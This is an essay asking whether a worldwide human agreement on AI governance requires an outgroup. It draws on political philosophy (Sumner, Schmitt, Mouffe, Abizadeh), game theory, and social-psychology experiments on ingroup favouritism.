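# Does Human Agreement About AI Need an Outgroup?

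## The objection and what it claims

Sociologists and psychologists call a group that a person counts as "us" an ingroup, and a group the person counts as "them" an outgroup. The distinction matters to AI policy because some proposed rules would have to hold nearly everywhere. If most governments limit the training of very powerful systems and a few do not, the work may move to those few countries, and the danger with it. People who want such rules therefore hope for an agreement that includes everyone, and some have tried to start one (the Pro-Human AI Declaration is an example). A common objection is that people stay united only against an outgroup, so a group that includes everyone must fall apart because it has no one to oppose.

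Written out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. An agreement on AI lasts only if the parties to it have cohesion, meaning that they are willing to bear costs for the group and to stay in it.
2. A group has cohesion only if it has an outgroup.
3. Humanity as a whole has no human outgroup.
4. So an agreement on AI that includes all of humanity cannot last.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Premise 2 is about outgroups of any kind and premise 3 only about human ones, so a defender has to add either that the outgroup must be human or that nothing non-human can have the same effect. Premise 1 also needs to be more specific. Two hundred nations might each be united by dislike of their neighbours and still keep a treaty with one another. To rule that out, the defender must specify that the cohesion has to be among all the parties, not just within each one.

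### Where the idea comes from

The classic source is *Folkways* (1906), by the American sociologist William Graham Sumner. He pictured early human society as small groups scattered over a territory, with peace, law and industry inside each group and war and plunder between them. He thought the war produced the peace, because a group that quarrels at home fights badly abroad and so develops government and law to stop the quarrels: "The exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside." On his account, the closer and stronger the neighbours are, the fiercer the fighting and the tighter the discipline on each side, and loyalty to one's own people grows along with hatred of outsiders.

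Sumner backed this with a long list of cases. He reported that many peoples used their word for "men" or "people" as the name of their own tribe, so that outsiders were something other than real human beings. The cases illustrate his theory more than they test it, since he picked them from a much larger collection. Some of what he wrote also fits the objection badly. He said that war is the normal relation to outsiders "except so far as agreements have modified it", which is a large exception if the question is whether outsiders can make agreements. He also discussed the medieval ideal of a single Christian community, which would have set all Christians against Muslims and other non-Christians. Despite this obvious outgroup, he wrote that the ideal "never could be realized", because people gave their loyalty to states, which could give them security in return. So even for Sumner an outgroup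 was not sufficient for cohesion, though it might still be necessary.

Sumner had traced hostility to war between neighbours, but Freud (1930), in *Civilization and Its Discontents*, traced it to instinct. He argued that people carry a store of aggression, and that a group can bind its members in love "so long as there are other people left over" to receive it. On Sumner's account, a group with no outsiders loses one strong reason for discipline but may find others. Freud's account implies that the members of such a group are still aggressive and will look for a target among themselves, which is why he wondered what the Soviets would do once they had wiped out their bourgeois. He also denied that working together for a common interest could hold a society together, because "instinctual passions are stronger than reasonable interests." Together, these two claims make the objection about as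 strong as anyone has made it, though Freud supported it with only a handful of historical examples and a theory of instinct.

In the popular version, the hostile neighbours come from space. The idea was already circulating in October 1917, when the philosopher John Dewey spoke at a New York dinner for a visiting Japanese mission. Dewey told the guests that someone had remarked that the best way to unite all nations would be an attack from another planet (Villard, Ishii and colleagues, 1917). He said the war against Germany was the next thing to it and had produced "nothing less than a world state", though one that excluded Germany. Thirty years later, the British politician Anthony Eden told a rally that he sometimes thought the people of this planet "will never really get together until they find someone" on Mars to be angry with, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Great minds*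 on the history blog Airminded.

Ronald Reagan made the idea famous. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), he said in a toast at the Geneva summit that November that news of an alien life form coming to attack the Earth on Halley's Comet would unite all the peoples of the world. Two weeks later he told students at a Maryland high school that he had said something similar in private to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He added that the two of them could not very well wait for an alien race to appear, but could bring people to the same realization themselves (Reagan Library, 1985). His best-known version is from a speech to the United Nations in September 1987: "Perhaps we need some outside, universal threat to make us recognize this common bond" (Reagan Library, 1987). A few sentences later, he suggested that war was an alien force already here.

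Gorbachev (1987) had already answered in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*. He declined to dispute that the two countries would unite against an invasion, but he thought it premature to worry about one when the nuclear threat had already entered "our common home".

People who quote Reagan in support of the objection read too much into his words. If aliens would unite humanity, then an enemy is enough to unite it. The objection needs the claim that nothing else is enough, which Eden made half in jest and Reagan, at the high school, more or less denied. The example is also awkward for the objection because aliens are not human, so anyone who finds it convincing has already granted that a non-human outgroup could unite humanity.

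The speeches also blur the distinction between a common enemy and a common threat. A common enemy is an agent that intends to harm several groups at once, while a common threat is anything that endangers them all, whether or not an agent is behind it. Within one paragraph, Reagan moved from invaders, who have intentions, to "war", which has none. A later article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) opens with the Geneva story and then uses "common enemy" for both terrorism and disease. If intention is what unites people, a disease or an AI accident should unite them much less than an invader would.

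### What people would have to share

"Agreement on AI" can mean at least three different things, and the objection has a different force against each.

- Value convergence: people's values become more alike.
- Agreement on a rule: the parties accept the same rule, each for whatever reasons it has.
- Cohesion: the parties will bear costs for one another and stay in the group when leaving would pay.

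Suppose every government accepts a rule that nobody may train an AI system above a certain size without foreign inspectors on site. One government fears losing control of such a system, another fears mass unemployment, and a third mostly wants to stop a richer neighbour from building one first. They agree completely on the rule, though their values are no closer than before. The example cannot show whether value convergence needs an outgroup, because no values converged. Accepting the rule apparently did not need one, since each government had its own reasons. The objection has force only later, when some government finds that it could gain by turning the inspectors away. Something then has to hold that government to the rule, and cohesion is one candidate.

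Sumner himself called this cooler kind of cooperation "antagonistic coöperation," in which two parties combine for a great common interest and suppress their smaller conflicts. He judged it "the most productive form of combination in high civilization." His examples included the townspeople and nomads of the Sahara, who were enemies by caste and race but needed each other because the nomads wanted shelter and the townspeople wanted messengers and transport. Sumner, the source of premise 2, therefore gives a critic some of the best material against premise 1. The Saharan example only partly helps the critic, however, because some of the joint enterprises for which the groups made up their quarrels were enterprises of plunder, which requires victims. Sumner's other main example, desert plants and animals that help each other survive drought, involves no such victims, but plants and animals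 don't negotiate agreements.

### What the outgroup would have to do

"Outgroup" is just as loose a word. It can mean a contrast group, which only marks where "us" ends, a rival, which competes for something both sides want, or an enemy, which intends harm. Despite his pessimism, Freud distinguished the last two, writing that "opposition is not necessarily enmity", although people misuse it as an occasion for enmity.

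If every government signed the inspection rule, a contrast group would still be easy to find, since people could contrast themselves with animals or with the AI systems themselves. A rival would be harder to find, though people might come to see AI systems that compete with them for work as one. An enemy of all humanity would be harder still, because it would have to be an agent that meant to harm everyone.

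This creates a problem for the objection that seems to me, on the argument's own terms, the central one.

On the mild reading, which requires only a contrast group, premise 2 is easy to believe, but premise 3 fails because humanity has many contrast groups. On the harsh reading, which requires an enemy, humanity does seem to lack one, but premise 2 becomes a bold claim about human psychology that needs evidence. A listener who accepts premise 2 in the mild sense and premise 3 in the harsh sense will find the argument convincing, even though it is invalid. The version worth testing uses "enemy" throughout, and it is also the closest to Sumner, Freud and Eden.

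### Two games

How much cohesion an agreement needs depends on what each party gains by breaking it. Game theorists distinguish two superficially similar situations. Suppose two governments, A and B, have each promised to limit the training of AI systems. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep or break the limit. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

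In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by one point by breaking the limit in either case, and the same is true for B, so both break it and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain the other will keep the limit still does better by cheating.

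In the stag hunt, cooperating is each player's best choice if, and only if, the others cooperate. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. To get from the first table to this one, swap the 3s and the 4s:

| Stag hunt | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

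Now A wants to keep the limit if B keeps it (4 against 3) and to break it if B breaks it (2 against 1), so A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep the limit. If A puts that probability at *p*, keeping the limit is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average, and breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping it is better whenever *p* is above one half. Each government needs only enough confidence that the other will keep the limit, and neither has to sacrifice anything for the other.

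Premise 1 is therefore much more plausible for the prisoner's dilemma than for the stag hunt. In the dilemma, something has to outweigh the one-point gain from cheating. Cohesion could do this if letting the other side down felt like a loss of more than one point, but so could a fine of more than one point, without any fellow feeling. In the stag hunt, inspectors who merely report what they see may be enough. A record of kept promises may also be enough, which fits Gorbachev's view in his 1987 speech that it is wrong in principle to demand trust before cooperation, since trust comes from "experience in co-operation".

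The tables also make Sumner's mechanism more exact. Suppose we add to the prisoner's dilemma an enemy that exploits any division, so that both governments lose two points whenever either breaks the limit. If B keeps the limit, A now gets 3 by keeping it and only 2 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets −1 by keeping it and 0 by breaking it. The enemy has turned the game into a stag hunt by removing the reward for cheating on a partner who cooperates, without making the governments fond of each other. The arithmetic is the same if the two points are lost to a flood or an AI accident. Whether an enemy's hostile intention adds anything beyond this is a question about psychology that we can't answer with payoff tables.

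People disagree about which game governments are in over AI. A government is in something like a stag hunt if it expects an unrestrained race to end badly even for the winner, but in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Two governments may disagree about which game they are in.

### What would count as evidence

The best tests of premise 1 are agreements that the parties could gain by breaking. If parties with no common loyalty, or with open dislike for each other, kept such an agreement for decades, that is evidence against the premise. It is much weaker evidence if nobody had anything to gain by cheating. Agreements that had good inspection and real penalties, but still collapsed when cohesion between the parties declined, would support the premise. A collapse after the parties' interests changed would show little, because cohesion might have had nothing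 to do with it.

Premise 2 is a claim of necessity, so one good counterexample would refute it, such as a group whose members make real sacrifices for one another over a long period with no enemy in view. But almost any group has some outsiders, and a determined defender of the premise can always point to them. The defender therefore has to say beforehand which role the outsiders must play, or no evidence could count against the premise. The premise would be supported if cohesion rose when an enemy appeared and fell when the enemy went away, with other things held fixed, and if nothing else could take the enemy's place.

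A correlation between loyalty and hostility is weak evidence for the objection. In *Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate?*, Brewer (1999) contrasts Sumner with the psychologist Gordon Allport on how the two are related. Both defined ethnocentrism, the habit of treating one's own group as the centre of everything, by positive feelings such as pride and loyalty. Sumner also believed that these feelings were directly correlated with contempt and hatred for outsiders. If loyal people are no more hostile than others, Sumner was wrong. If they are more hostile, the reason might be that loyalty produces hostility, whereas the objection claims that loyalty can't survive without someone to be hostile to.

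Premise 3 is true by definition if it covers only human outgroups. Whether something non-human can take their place is an empirical question. The objection would be weakened if people who saw machines, or a danger with no agent behind it, as humanity's outgroup became more willing to make sacrifices for foreigners, and strengthened if they responded by looking for other humans to blame.

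## Whether "we" logically requires "they"

Some political philosophers defend premise 2 on logical grounds, whereas Sumner appealed to war and Freud to instinct. They hold that a group with no outsider is incoherent, much like a wife without a spouse. If they are right, no amount of goodwill could produce a "we" made up of all human beings, and no experiment is needed to show this.

### Schmitt's enemy

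The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* that the distinction between friend and enemy marks off politics in the way that the distinction between good and evil marks off morality. An enemy, for Schmitt, is an organised group that one's own group might have to fight, with "the real possibility of physical killing." The enemy need not be wicked, and trading with him may even be profitable. A private grudge does not make someone an enemy in this sense. War has to remain possible, though it need not be under way or desirable.

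Schmitt concluded that every state presupposes other states, so a world state covering all of humanity cannot exist. He wrote that humanity as such "has no enemy, at least not on this planet", because an enemy is still a human being. He thought that a state claiming to fight for humanity is only taking a word that belongs to everyone and using it against an opponent. He expected such wars to be especially cruel, because the opponent is treated as an outlaw from the human race.

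Most of this follows from Schmitt's definition. If politics means the possibility of an enemy, then a humanity without enemies has no politics. Schmitt imagined a world so unified that nobody could conceive of a war or a civil war in it, and he did not call it impossible. He wrote that it would have culture, economics, morality, law and art, but neither politics nor a state. He did not know whether or when it would come. A treaty on AI could be part of that world's law.

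He also made a claim that does not follow from the definition. People whom only economics and traffic connected would have no more in common than the tenants of one building or the passengers on one bus, he wrote, and they could not become more than that "in the absence of an adversary." This is the objection's premise 2 again, as a claim about what binds people, and Schmitt supported it only with the comparison. (Tenants do sometimes band together, but usually against a landlord.)

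Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, argues that Schmitt conflates two kinds of sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is final authority over the people inside a state, and external sovereignty is independence from powers outside it. A world government could have internal sovereignty even if there were no outside powers. Schmitt's own text supports this argument, since he wrote that a state must sometimes declare enemies at home and that politics would end only if civil war were ruled out forever. By that criterion, a world government that might one day face rebels would be political even with no foreigners. Schmitt could reply that a state with armed rebels is already breaking up, but his criterion requires only that armed conflict be possible.

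### Mouffe's milder version

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe borrows from Schmitt but drops the requirement that outsiders be enemies. Mouffe (2010), in *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, says that a political "us" can exist only by marking off a "them", because a thing has an identity only by differing from something else. She calls this something else the "constitutive outside", Henry Staten's term for a group of ideas in the philosopher Jacques Derrida. The relation between "us" and "them" may be peaceful. It turns hostile when people begin to see those who were merely different as a threat to their identity or existence, which Mouffe thinks can always happen. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

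For her argument to count against a group of all human beings, it has to run roughly like this:

1. A group has an identity only if it differs from something.
2. That something lies outside the group.
3. It consists of other people.
4. Those people could become enemies.

Abizadeh accepts step 1 but denies that the rest follows. He argues that Mouffe confuses difference with alterity, meaning the actual existence of an Other. Derrida's point about difference concerns meaning, and people can understand a contrast even if no one is actually on the other side of it. On an island where every adult is married, the islanders are still married, and the word "married" still makes sense because they know what it would be to be single.

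In *Community Beyond Hegemony?* (2019), the Russian-politics scholar Viatcheslav Morozov defends Mouffe and her co-author Ernesto Laclau against Abizadeh. He argues that Abizadeh pictures society as a collection of individuals and then looks for the individuals whom a group leaves out, while Mouffe is talking about political positions. A movement can win over an opponent, even an important leader, and remain just as opposed to the position that person gave up. Morozov also cites Laclau's argument that a border between things that are merely different is not really a border, since nothing prevents one side from shading into the other. On this view, a real border requires a "them" whose success would make "us" impossible.

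This defends Mouffe but makes her much less useful to anyone arguing against worldwide agreement. If a group has to exclude only a position, it can include every human being, as long as it rejects something. The governments that sign the inspection rule from the previous section could define themselves against unlimited racing, and the rule would mean just as much if the last holdout signed. Morozov answers that excluded positions tend to become attached to particular people. Stalin's "enemies of the people" was so vague a category that it could include anyone from a peasant to a party leader. He also mentions Jean Charles de Menezes, whom British anti-terrorist officers shot by mistake after the London bombings of July 2005. These cases show that a hunt for bad positions can end in the killing of people, but not that it has to, as the logical argument claims.

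Mouffe's own position is less demanding than the objection. She rejects a "World Republic" in which all human beings would be citizens, but she does not deny the need for institutions to regulate relations between countries. She wants these institutions to leave room for different forms of society and to have no single centre of power. An AI treaty with inspectors could meet those conditions, though one that let a world authority shut down laboratories by force might not.

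### Recognition and dialogue

Two older arguments start from what a single person needs. Hegel argues that I can see myself as a self only if someone else recognises me as one, and that I must also recognise them as a self. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that a person's sense of self can develop only in dialogue. A defender of premise 2 applies the same reasoning to groups. A nation also seems to need another nation to recognise it, or to talk with in working out who it is, and there is no other humanity to do this for humanity.

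Abizadeh argues that both arguments commit a fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole has some property because each of its parts does. Every player in a chess club needs an opponent, but the club as a whole doesn't, because its members can play one another. Similarly, Abizadeh writes in a passage that Morozov quotes, the recognition that a collective identity requires "can come solely from the (other) individuals who make up that collectivity". The dialogue can also take place among members.

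Suppose the world contained only two people, Ada and Ben, who recognise each other and talk. Each has everything that Hegel and Taylor say a person needs. Nothing in either premise prevents Ada and Ben from thinking of themselves as "we", even though nobody exists outside the pair. The premise about individuals can therefore be true when the conclusion about groups is false, so the inference is invalid.

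A careful defender will add the premise that a group is itself a self, with a sense of who it is that goes beyond what its members think. If every self needs recognition from another self, and groups are selves, then groups need it too. This inference applies a general rule to a new case, so it does not commit the fallacy of composition. But the defender still has to show that the rule covers groups, because a group can hold a conversation among its own members, whereas a person cannot hold one among her organs. Even if the rule does cover groups, "another self" need not mean "another group". Ada is a self distinct from the pair she belongs to, so she could be the other self that recognizes it.

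The defender might also say that recognition from a group's own members is worth little, like a prize that a company awards to itself. This objection has some force, since a breakaway region whose inhabitants all regard it as a state still wants foreign governments to agree. But it wants their agreement largely because it has to deal with them, over borders and trade for example, and humanity has no foreign governments to deal with. Members' recognition also has value when they are free to refuse it, as governments are when asked to sign a treaty.

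The starting premises are also open to question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*, theorists argue that recognition can "help form, or even determine" our sense of who we are. If recognition only helps, its absence would weaken an identity without making it impossible. In a footnote to an article on Hegel and world politics, Lee cites Bartelson and Lebow, who think identities can form without any contrast between Self and Other.

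### What could stand in for a human outsider

Abizadeh's reply depends on a looser idea of what an Other is. Morozov reports that he distinguishes four kinds, according to how many members the Other shares with the group. The examples here are a chess club and humanity:

| Kind of Other | Members in common | For a chess club | For humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | None | A club in another town | Chimpanzees |
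| Overlapping | Some | The local choir, if a few members sing | A farm, counting both people and animals |
| Encompassed | All of the Other's | The club's junior section | Any nation, or any one person |
| Encompassing | All of the group's | The national chess federation | All living things |

Humanity has every kind of Other except an external human one. Morozov objects that an Other inside the group cannot be a constitutive outside, because an outside is by definition beyond the group's border. That is true, but it does not settle whether every identity needs such an outside.

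A stand-in that provides only a contrast may not be enough. If a group needs recognition, the stand-in must be able to recognise something. That rules out most animals and possibly today's AI systems, but not the group's own members.

A group can also contrast itself with its own past. Several scholars of the European Union have suggested that Europe's Other is its own past of repeated wars, and that a union with such an Other can be kinder to foreigners. Morozov doubts this. He argues that when a past matters in politics, some people alive today will probably hold a view of history that doesn't fit the official one, and they become the real Other. Sergei Prozorov, whom he cites, makes the stronger claim that nobody can reject a period of time without also rejecting some part of the present world. Bahar Rumelili adds that the idea takes for granted a group that already shares one past, when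 the group itself is what needs explaining.

Rumelili's point is a good argument against the idea that a rejected past can create a group from nothing. It has less force against the idea that a rejected past can provide a contrast for a group that already has members. Morozov is making a prediction about politics, which he qualifies with "most probably". His prediction looks right in some cases, such as a Europe that defines itself against nationalism and still has plenty of nationalists to oppose. It looks weaker where the past has almost no defenders, as with smallpox.

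The advantage of an imagined alternative is that it need never have happened. Mouffe comes close to this idea in a later essay, *The affects of democracy*, where she writes that every political order rests on "the exclusion of other possibilities", and possibilities are not people. The parties to an AI treaty could define themselves against the world they expect to get without it. But people may disagree about what that world would be like, whereas survivors of a war at least know what happened to them.

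### The case of a world state

The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt has to solve this problem because his best-known prediction depends on it. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that a single body will eventually hold a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks that people and groups struggle for recognition, and that anarchy between states tends to push this struggle towards a stable world state, partly because war becomes more and more destructive.

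But if a state can have an identity only when another state recognises it, the last merger would remove what drove the process. The world state would have nobody to recognise it and might break up again, so it would not be a stable end. Wendt's theory works only if one of the substitutes is good enough. The world state and its members might recognise each other, or people might contrast their present with the centuries of anarchy behind them.

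Wendt's critics have mostly attacked other parts of the theory. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), published with Wendt's reply, Vaughn Shannon objected that the theory leaves too little room for human agency. If Shannon is right, people could choose not to build a world state, but the idea of one would still be coherent. Morozov criticises Wendt for modelling political actors on individual personalities. If states are not much like persons, Wendt has less reason to think that a desire for recognition drives them together, but there is also less reason to think that a world state would be lonely.

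### Who speaks for humanity

Mouffe and Morozov have a further reply, which does not require anyone outside the group. In the theory Mouffe developed with Laclau, hegemony is the process by which one part of a community comes to represent the whole. Political parties do this when each presents its programme as the national interest. Mouffe expects the same globally, arguing that a world republic could only mean the rule of one dominant power, which would identify its interests with humanity's and treat "any disagreement as an illegitimate challenge" to its leadership. Schmitt had made the same point more bluntly with "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat," a line he adapted from Proudhon.

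This could happen with AI. Suppose the two countries with the most advanced systems write a rule that freezes everyone's capabilities at their present level, and call it a rule for the safety of humanity. A third country that refuses may have a reasonable complaint about being held permanently in third place, but it now looks like an enemy of humanity. The group's claim to be universal has given it a human outgroup.

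This seems right as a warning about how to draft an agreement, but it is less convincing as a proof that the agreement must fail. Many countries have held together for a long time despite persistent quarrels over who speaks for the nation. Mouffe even regards such quarrels as a condition of healthy democracy when they take place between adversaries who accept common procedures. So her theory predicts that members of a group of all humanity would argue with each other, but not that the group would break up.

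Morozov adds that anyone who tries to build an all-inclusive community will meet resistance from those who benefit from the present order. His example is "Not in Our Name", a protest movement against the American "war on terror". Its "our" could include everybody, but the government waging that war was still its opponent. That government was an obstacle to the movement's aims, whereas premise 2 requires an opponent without which the members would drift apart. A group can face obstacles without depending on them to stay together.

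### From logic to psychology

Morozov himself says that it makes no sense to question whether a universal human identity exists, since people refer to it all the time in everyday life. His doubts are about its role in politics. Abizadeh concludes only that a shared global identity is logically possible. It may face many obstacles, he writes, but "metaphysical impossibility and conceptual confusion are not among them." This leaves open whether one will ever form in practice.

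Mouffe's thesis has the opposite limitation. It concerns what a "we" needs in order to have a meaning, and implies nothing about how much its members will sacrifice for one another. If psychologists found that a hostile group nearby made no difference to people's sacrifices for their own group, she could accept the finding, because the members would still be contrasting themselves with somebody. The same finding would count against Sumner's and Freud's claims, which do concern sacrifice.

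## Whether loyalty to one's own group produces hostility to others

Sumner and Freud both predicted that people who are loyal to their own group would also be hostile to some other group, which psychologists can test. The best-known early experiments, by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, seemed to show that people will take sides for almost no reason.

### The minimal group experiments

Tajfel described the first of these experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, he used sixty-four Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, who came in groups of eight and already knew each other. The boys estimated the number of dots on a screen, and Tajfel then told each one, at random, that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In a second experiment, he told boys that they preferred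 the paintings of either Klee or Kandinsky. Tajfel used these criteria because they were what Hornsey's *Social identity theory* (2008) calls "meaningless and arbitrary".

Each boy then sat alone in a cubicle and divided points, worth real money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and their groups. He never gave points to himself, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes, so he could not profit from his own choices. He chose one column from a printed matrix. A shortened matrix of the kind Tajfel used looks like this:

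| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group | 7 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Boy in other group | 1 | 9 | 13 | 25 |

Column 4 gives the most points to the boy's own group and the most in total, so a boy who only wanted to help his own group would always choose it. Column 3 gives both groups the same number of points. Column 1 gives the boy's own group its largest lead, six points, but the member of his group receives 7 points instead of the 19 he would get in column 4.

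*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament, 1971) reported how boys divided money between their own group and another. The total payout had no significant effect on their choices. Their own group's profit had some effect, but the clearest effect came from trying to put their group as far ahead of the other as possible, even when this cost their group money. Fairness also mattered, so the boys typically chose a compromise rather than the most extreme option.

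This is the best laboratory evidence for the objection. The two groups had no quarrel or shared history, and a boy gained nothing by favouring his own. Muzafer Sherif had explained hostility by real competition between groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979) used the result to argue against him that such competition is often sufficient for discrimination but not necessary. A defender of the objection could add that if a random label makes people want to be ahead of another group, then being ahead may be part of what people get out of belonging, and humanity as a whole has no other group to be ahead of.

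Lemyre and Smith, who counted more than twenty experiments supporting Tajfel's effect, proposed a mechanism that would fit this argument. Sorting people into groups may threaten their self-esteem, which they then restore by discriminating against the other group. On this account, though, members of a group of all human beings would not face that threat or have an outgroup to discriminate against, because nobody would have sorted them against anyone else.

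There are two further problems with using the minimal groups to defend premise 2, the claim that a group has cohesion only if it has an outgroup. First, the boys were spending the experimenters' money. A boy who chose column 1 gave up nothing himself and made a teammate bear the cost, so his choice is not evidence of cohesion. Second, Sumner thought war made people loyal, but Tajfel's boys favoured their own group without a war or any other threat. If that favouritism counts as loyalty, the experiments are evidence against Sumner's mechanism.

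### Brewer's case for separating the two

Brewer argues that attachment to one's own group comes first and that hostility to others is a separate matter. Part of her evidence comes from a survey of thirty ethnic groups in East Africa that she conducted with Donald Campbell. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. But how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from other groups.

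The survey covered only thirty groups, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.36, and a modest link remains possible. The result does count against Sumner's strong claim that loyalty and hatred "all grow together". Rating a group as honest is also quite different from being willing to make sacrifices for it.

Brewer's other main evidence is a change to Tajfel's procedure. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues had people hand out something unpleasant instead of money, the bias towards their own group almost disappeared. Lehr and colleagues (2017) give aversive noise and unpleasant tasks as examples. People seem willing to give outsiders less of a good thing but reluctant to give them more of a bad one. (The contrast is less clean than it sounds, because Tajfel's first series also included some penalties, and the boys favoured their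 own group there too.)

Brewer explains group loyalty without appealing to war, arguing that human beings cannot survive alone and so have to share food, information and help with others who might not return the favour. They need to trust some people to get help, but would be exploited if they trusted everyone. A group boundary solves this problem by marking a set of people whom one can trust without knowing them personally. On this account, outsiders are people whom this trust does not cover. Members need to know who the outsiders are, but don't need to dislike them.

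In Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Hate Other Groups To Love Your Own* (2007), she said many people still believe that a group's cohesion depends on conflict with other groups, "but the evidence doesn't ..."

### A game that tells love from hate

It is usually hard to tell from people's behaviour in a conflict whether they want to protect their own group or hurt the other. A soldier, for example, may volunteer for either reason. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game that separates the two motives, the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma–Maximizing Difference game.

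Two teams of three play against each other. Each player starts with ten tokens and can divide them among three uses. The payoffs for each token, in money units, are:

| Use of one token | The player | Each of two teammates | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Between-group pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A player who contributes a token to either pool loses one unit compared with keeping it, while the team gains one. So contributing is a sacrifice for the group, which the minimal group experiments lacked. The only difference between the pools is that the between-group pool also takes three units from the opponents.

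Suppose Carla puts all ten of her tokens in the within-group pool, Dev puts all ten of his in the between-group pool, and Ewa keeps hers. Their three opponents keep everything.

- Carla and Dev each get 10 from Carla's tokens and 10 from Dev's, or 20 in all.
- Ewa gets the same 20 from her teammates' tokens and another 20 for the tokens she kept, or 40 in all.
- Each opponent gets 20 for the kept tokens and loses 10 because of Dev, which leaves 10.

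If Dev had used the within-group pool instead, he, Carla and Ewa would have earned the same amounts, and each opponent would have had 20. So his choice of pool shows what he wants for the other team. Each player earns 30 if all six put everything in the within-group pool, but ends with nothing if they all use the between-group pool, because each earns 30 from teammates and loses 30 to opponents.

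Halevy and colleagues compared this game with an older version that has no within-group pool, so players can't help teammates without hurting the opponents. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that contributions to the between-group pool, which hurts the opponents, were about 30% in the older game and about 6% in the new one. A player who was indifferent to the opponents would have had no reason to prefer either pool, so the 6% rate suggests that people were actively avoiding harm. Total contributions also rose when players could help their team without hurting anyone. This counts against premise 2, which implies that removing conflict from group membership should make people less willing to sacrifice. In a later experiment, players similarly preferred the within-group pool, even after several rounds in which only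 the between-group pool was available.

These results seem to contradict Tajfel's. The boys in his experiment gave up money to get a lead over the other group, while Halevy's players turned down a lead that would have cost them nothing. The most likely explanation is that Tajfel's boys usually got their lead by giving the other group less, whereas Halevy's players had to take money away from the other group. Mummendey's experiments point to the same difference.

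The wider literature supports the main point. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined many experiments on whether people cooperate more with their own group and found that they do, by an average of *d* = 0.32, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision towards an insider will be more generous than one towards an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

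The gap was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other just receives it, and 0.42 in games where each player's result depended on what the other did. It was also larger when both players knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one of them knew. This fits Brewer's account, because whether the insider knows about the shared membership should matter much more to people hoping for cooperation in return than to people acting simply out of affection. Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the gap came from favouring insiders and not from treating outsiders badly.

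### When hostility does appear

Players in most of these experiments had no reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, which have perhaps the strongest historic rivalry in the German league. One Schalke fan said of Dortmund's fans that "they're bad people, just bad people." Each fan was in a team of three who supported the same club, and had €40 to keep or contribute. The opposing team supported the same club, an ordinary competitor or the hated rival. The researchers paid six randomly chosen participants according to their decisions.

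Weisel and Böhm also changed the game for some of the fans so that the between-group pool helped the opponents instead of hurting them. These fans could express hatred only by choosing the pool that left the opponents out. A second study used supporters of political parties. People were generally reluctant to harm even a hated rival, and stronger enmity made a difference only in the version where they could refuse to help. They were more willing, however, to harm an outgroup based on morality, meaning one whose members share moral convictions that the player's own group rejects.

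A later study, *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, cast doubt on this exception. Its morality-based groups showed stronger favouritism towards their own members but no stronger hostility to outsiders, and the researchers concluded that a difference in moral beliefs is not enough to turn favouritism into hostility. Real political parties are divided by more than their beliefs. For example, either party might come to govern the other's supporters, who may fear what would happen then.

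Several findings suggest that loyalty to one's own group leads to hostility when combined with fear. Brewer cites a study by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing, which found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking Whites or Whites in general. Brewer's interpretation is that loyalty and hostility go together only where people perceive a conflict. In Britain, football fans' hostility to rivals depended partly on how threatened they felt, according to the University of Kent's *Hostility towards rival football fans is influenced by age, gender and feelings of threat* (2022). Harvey Whitehouse, the study's senior author, said that even identity fusion, an extreme attachment that can make people willing to die for a group, can be expressed peacefully.

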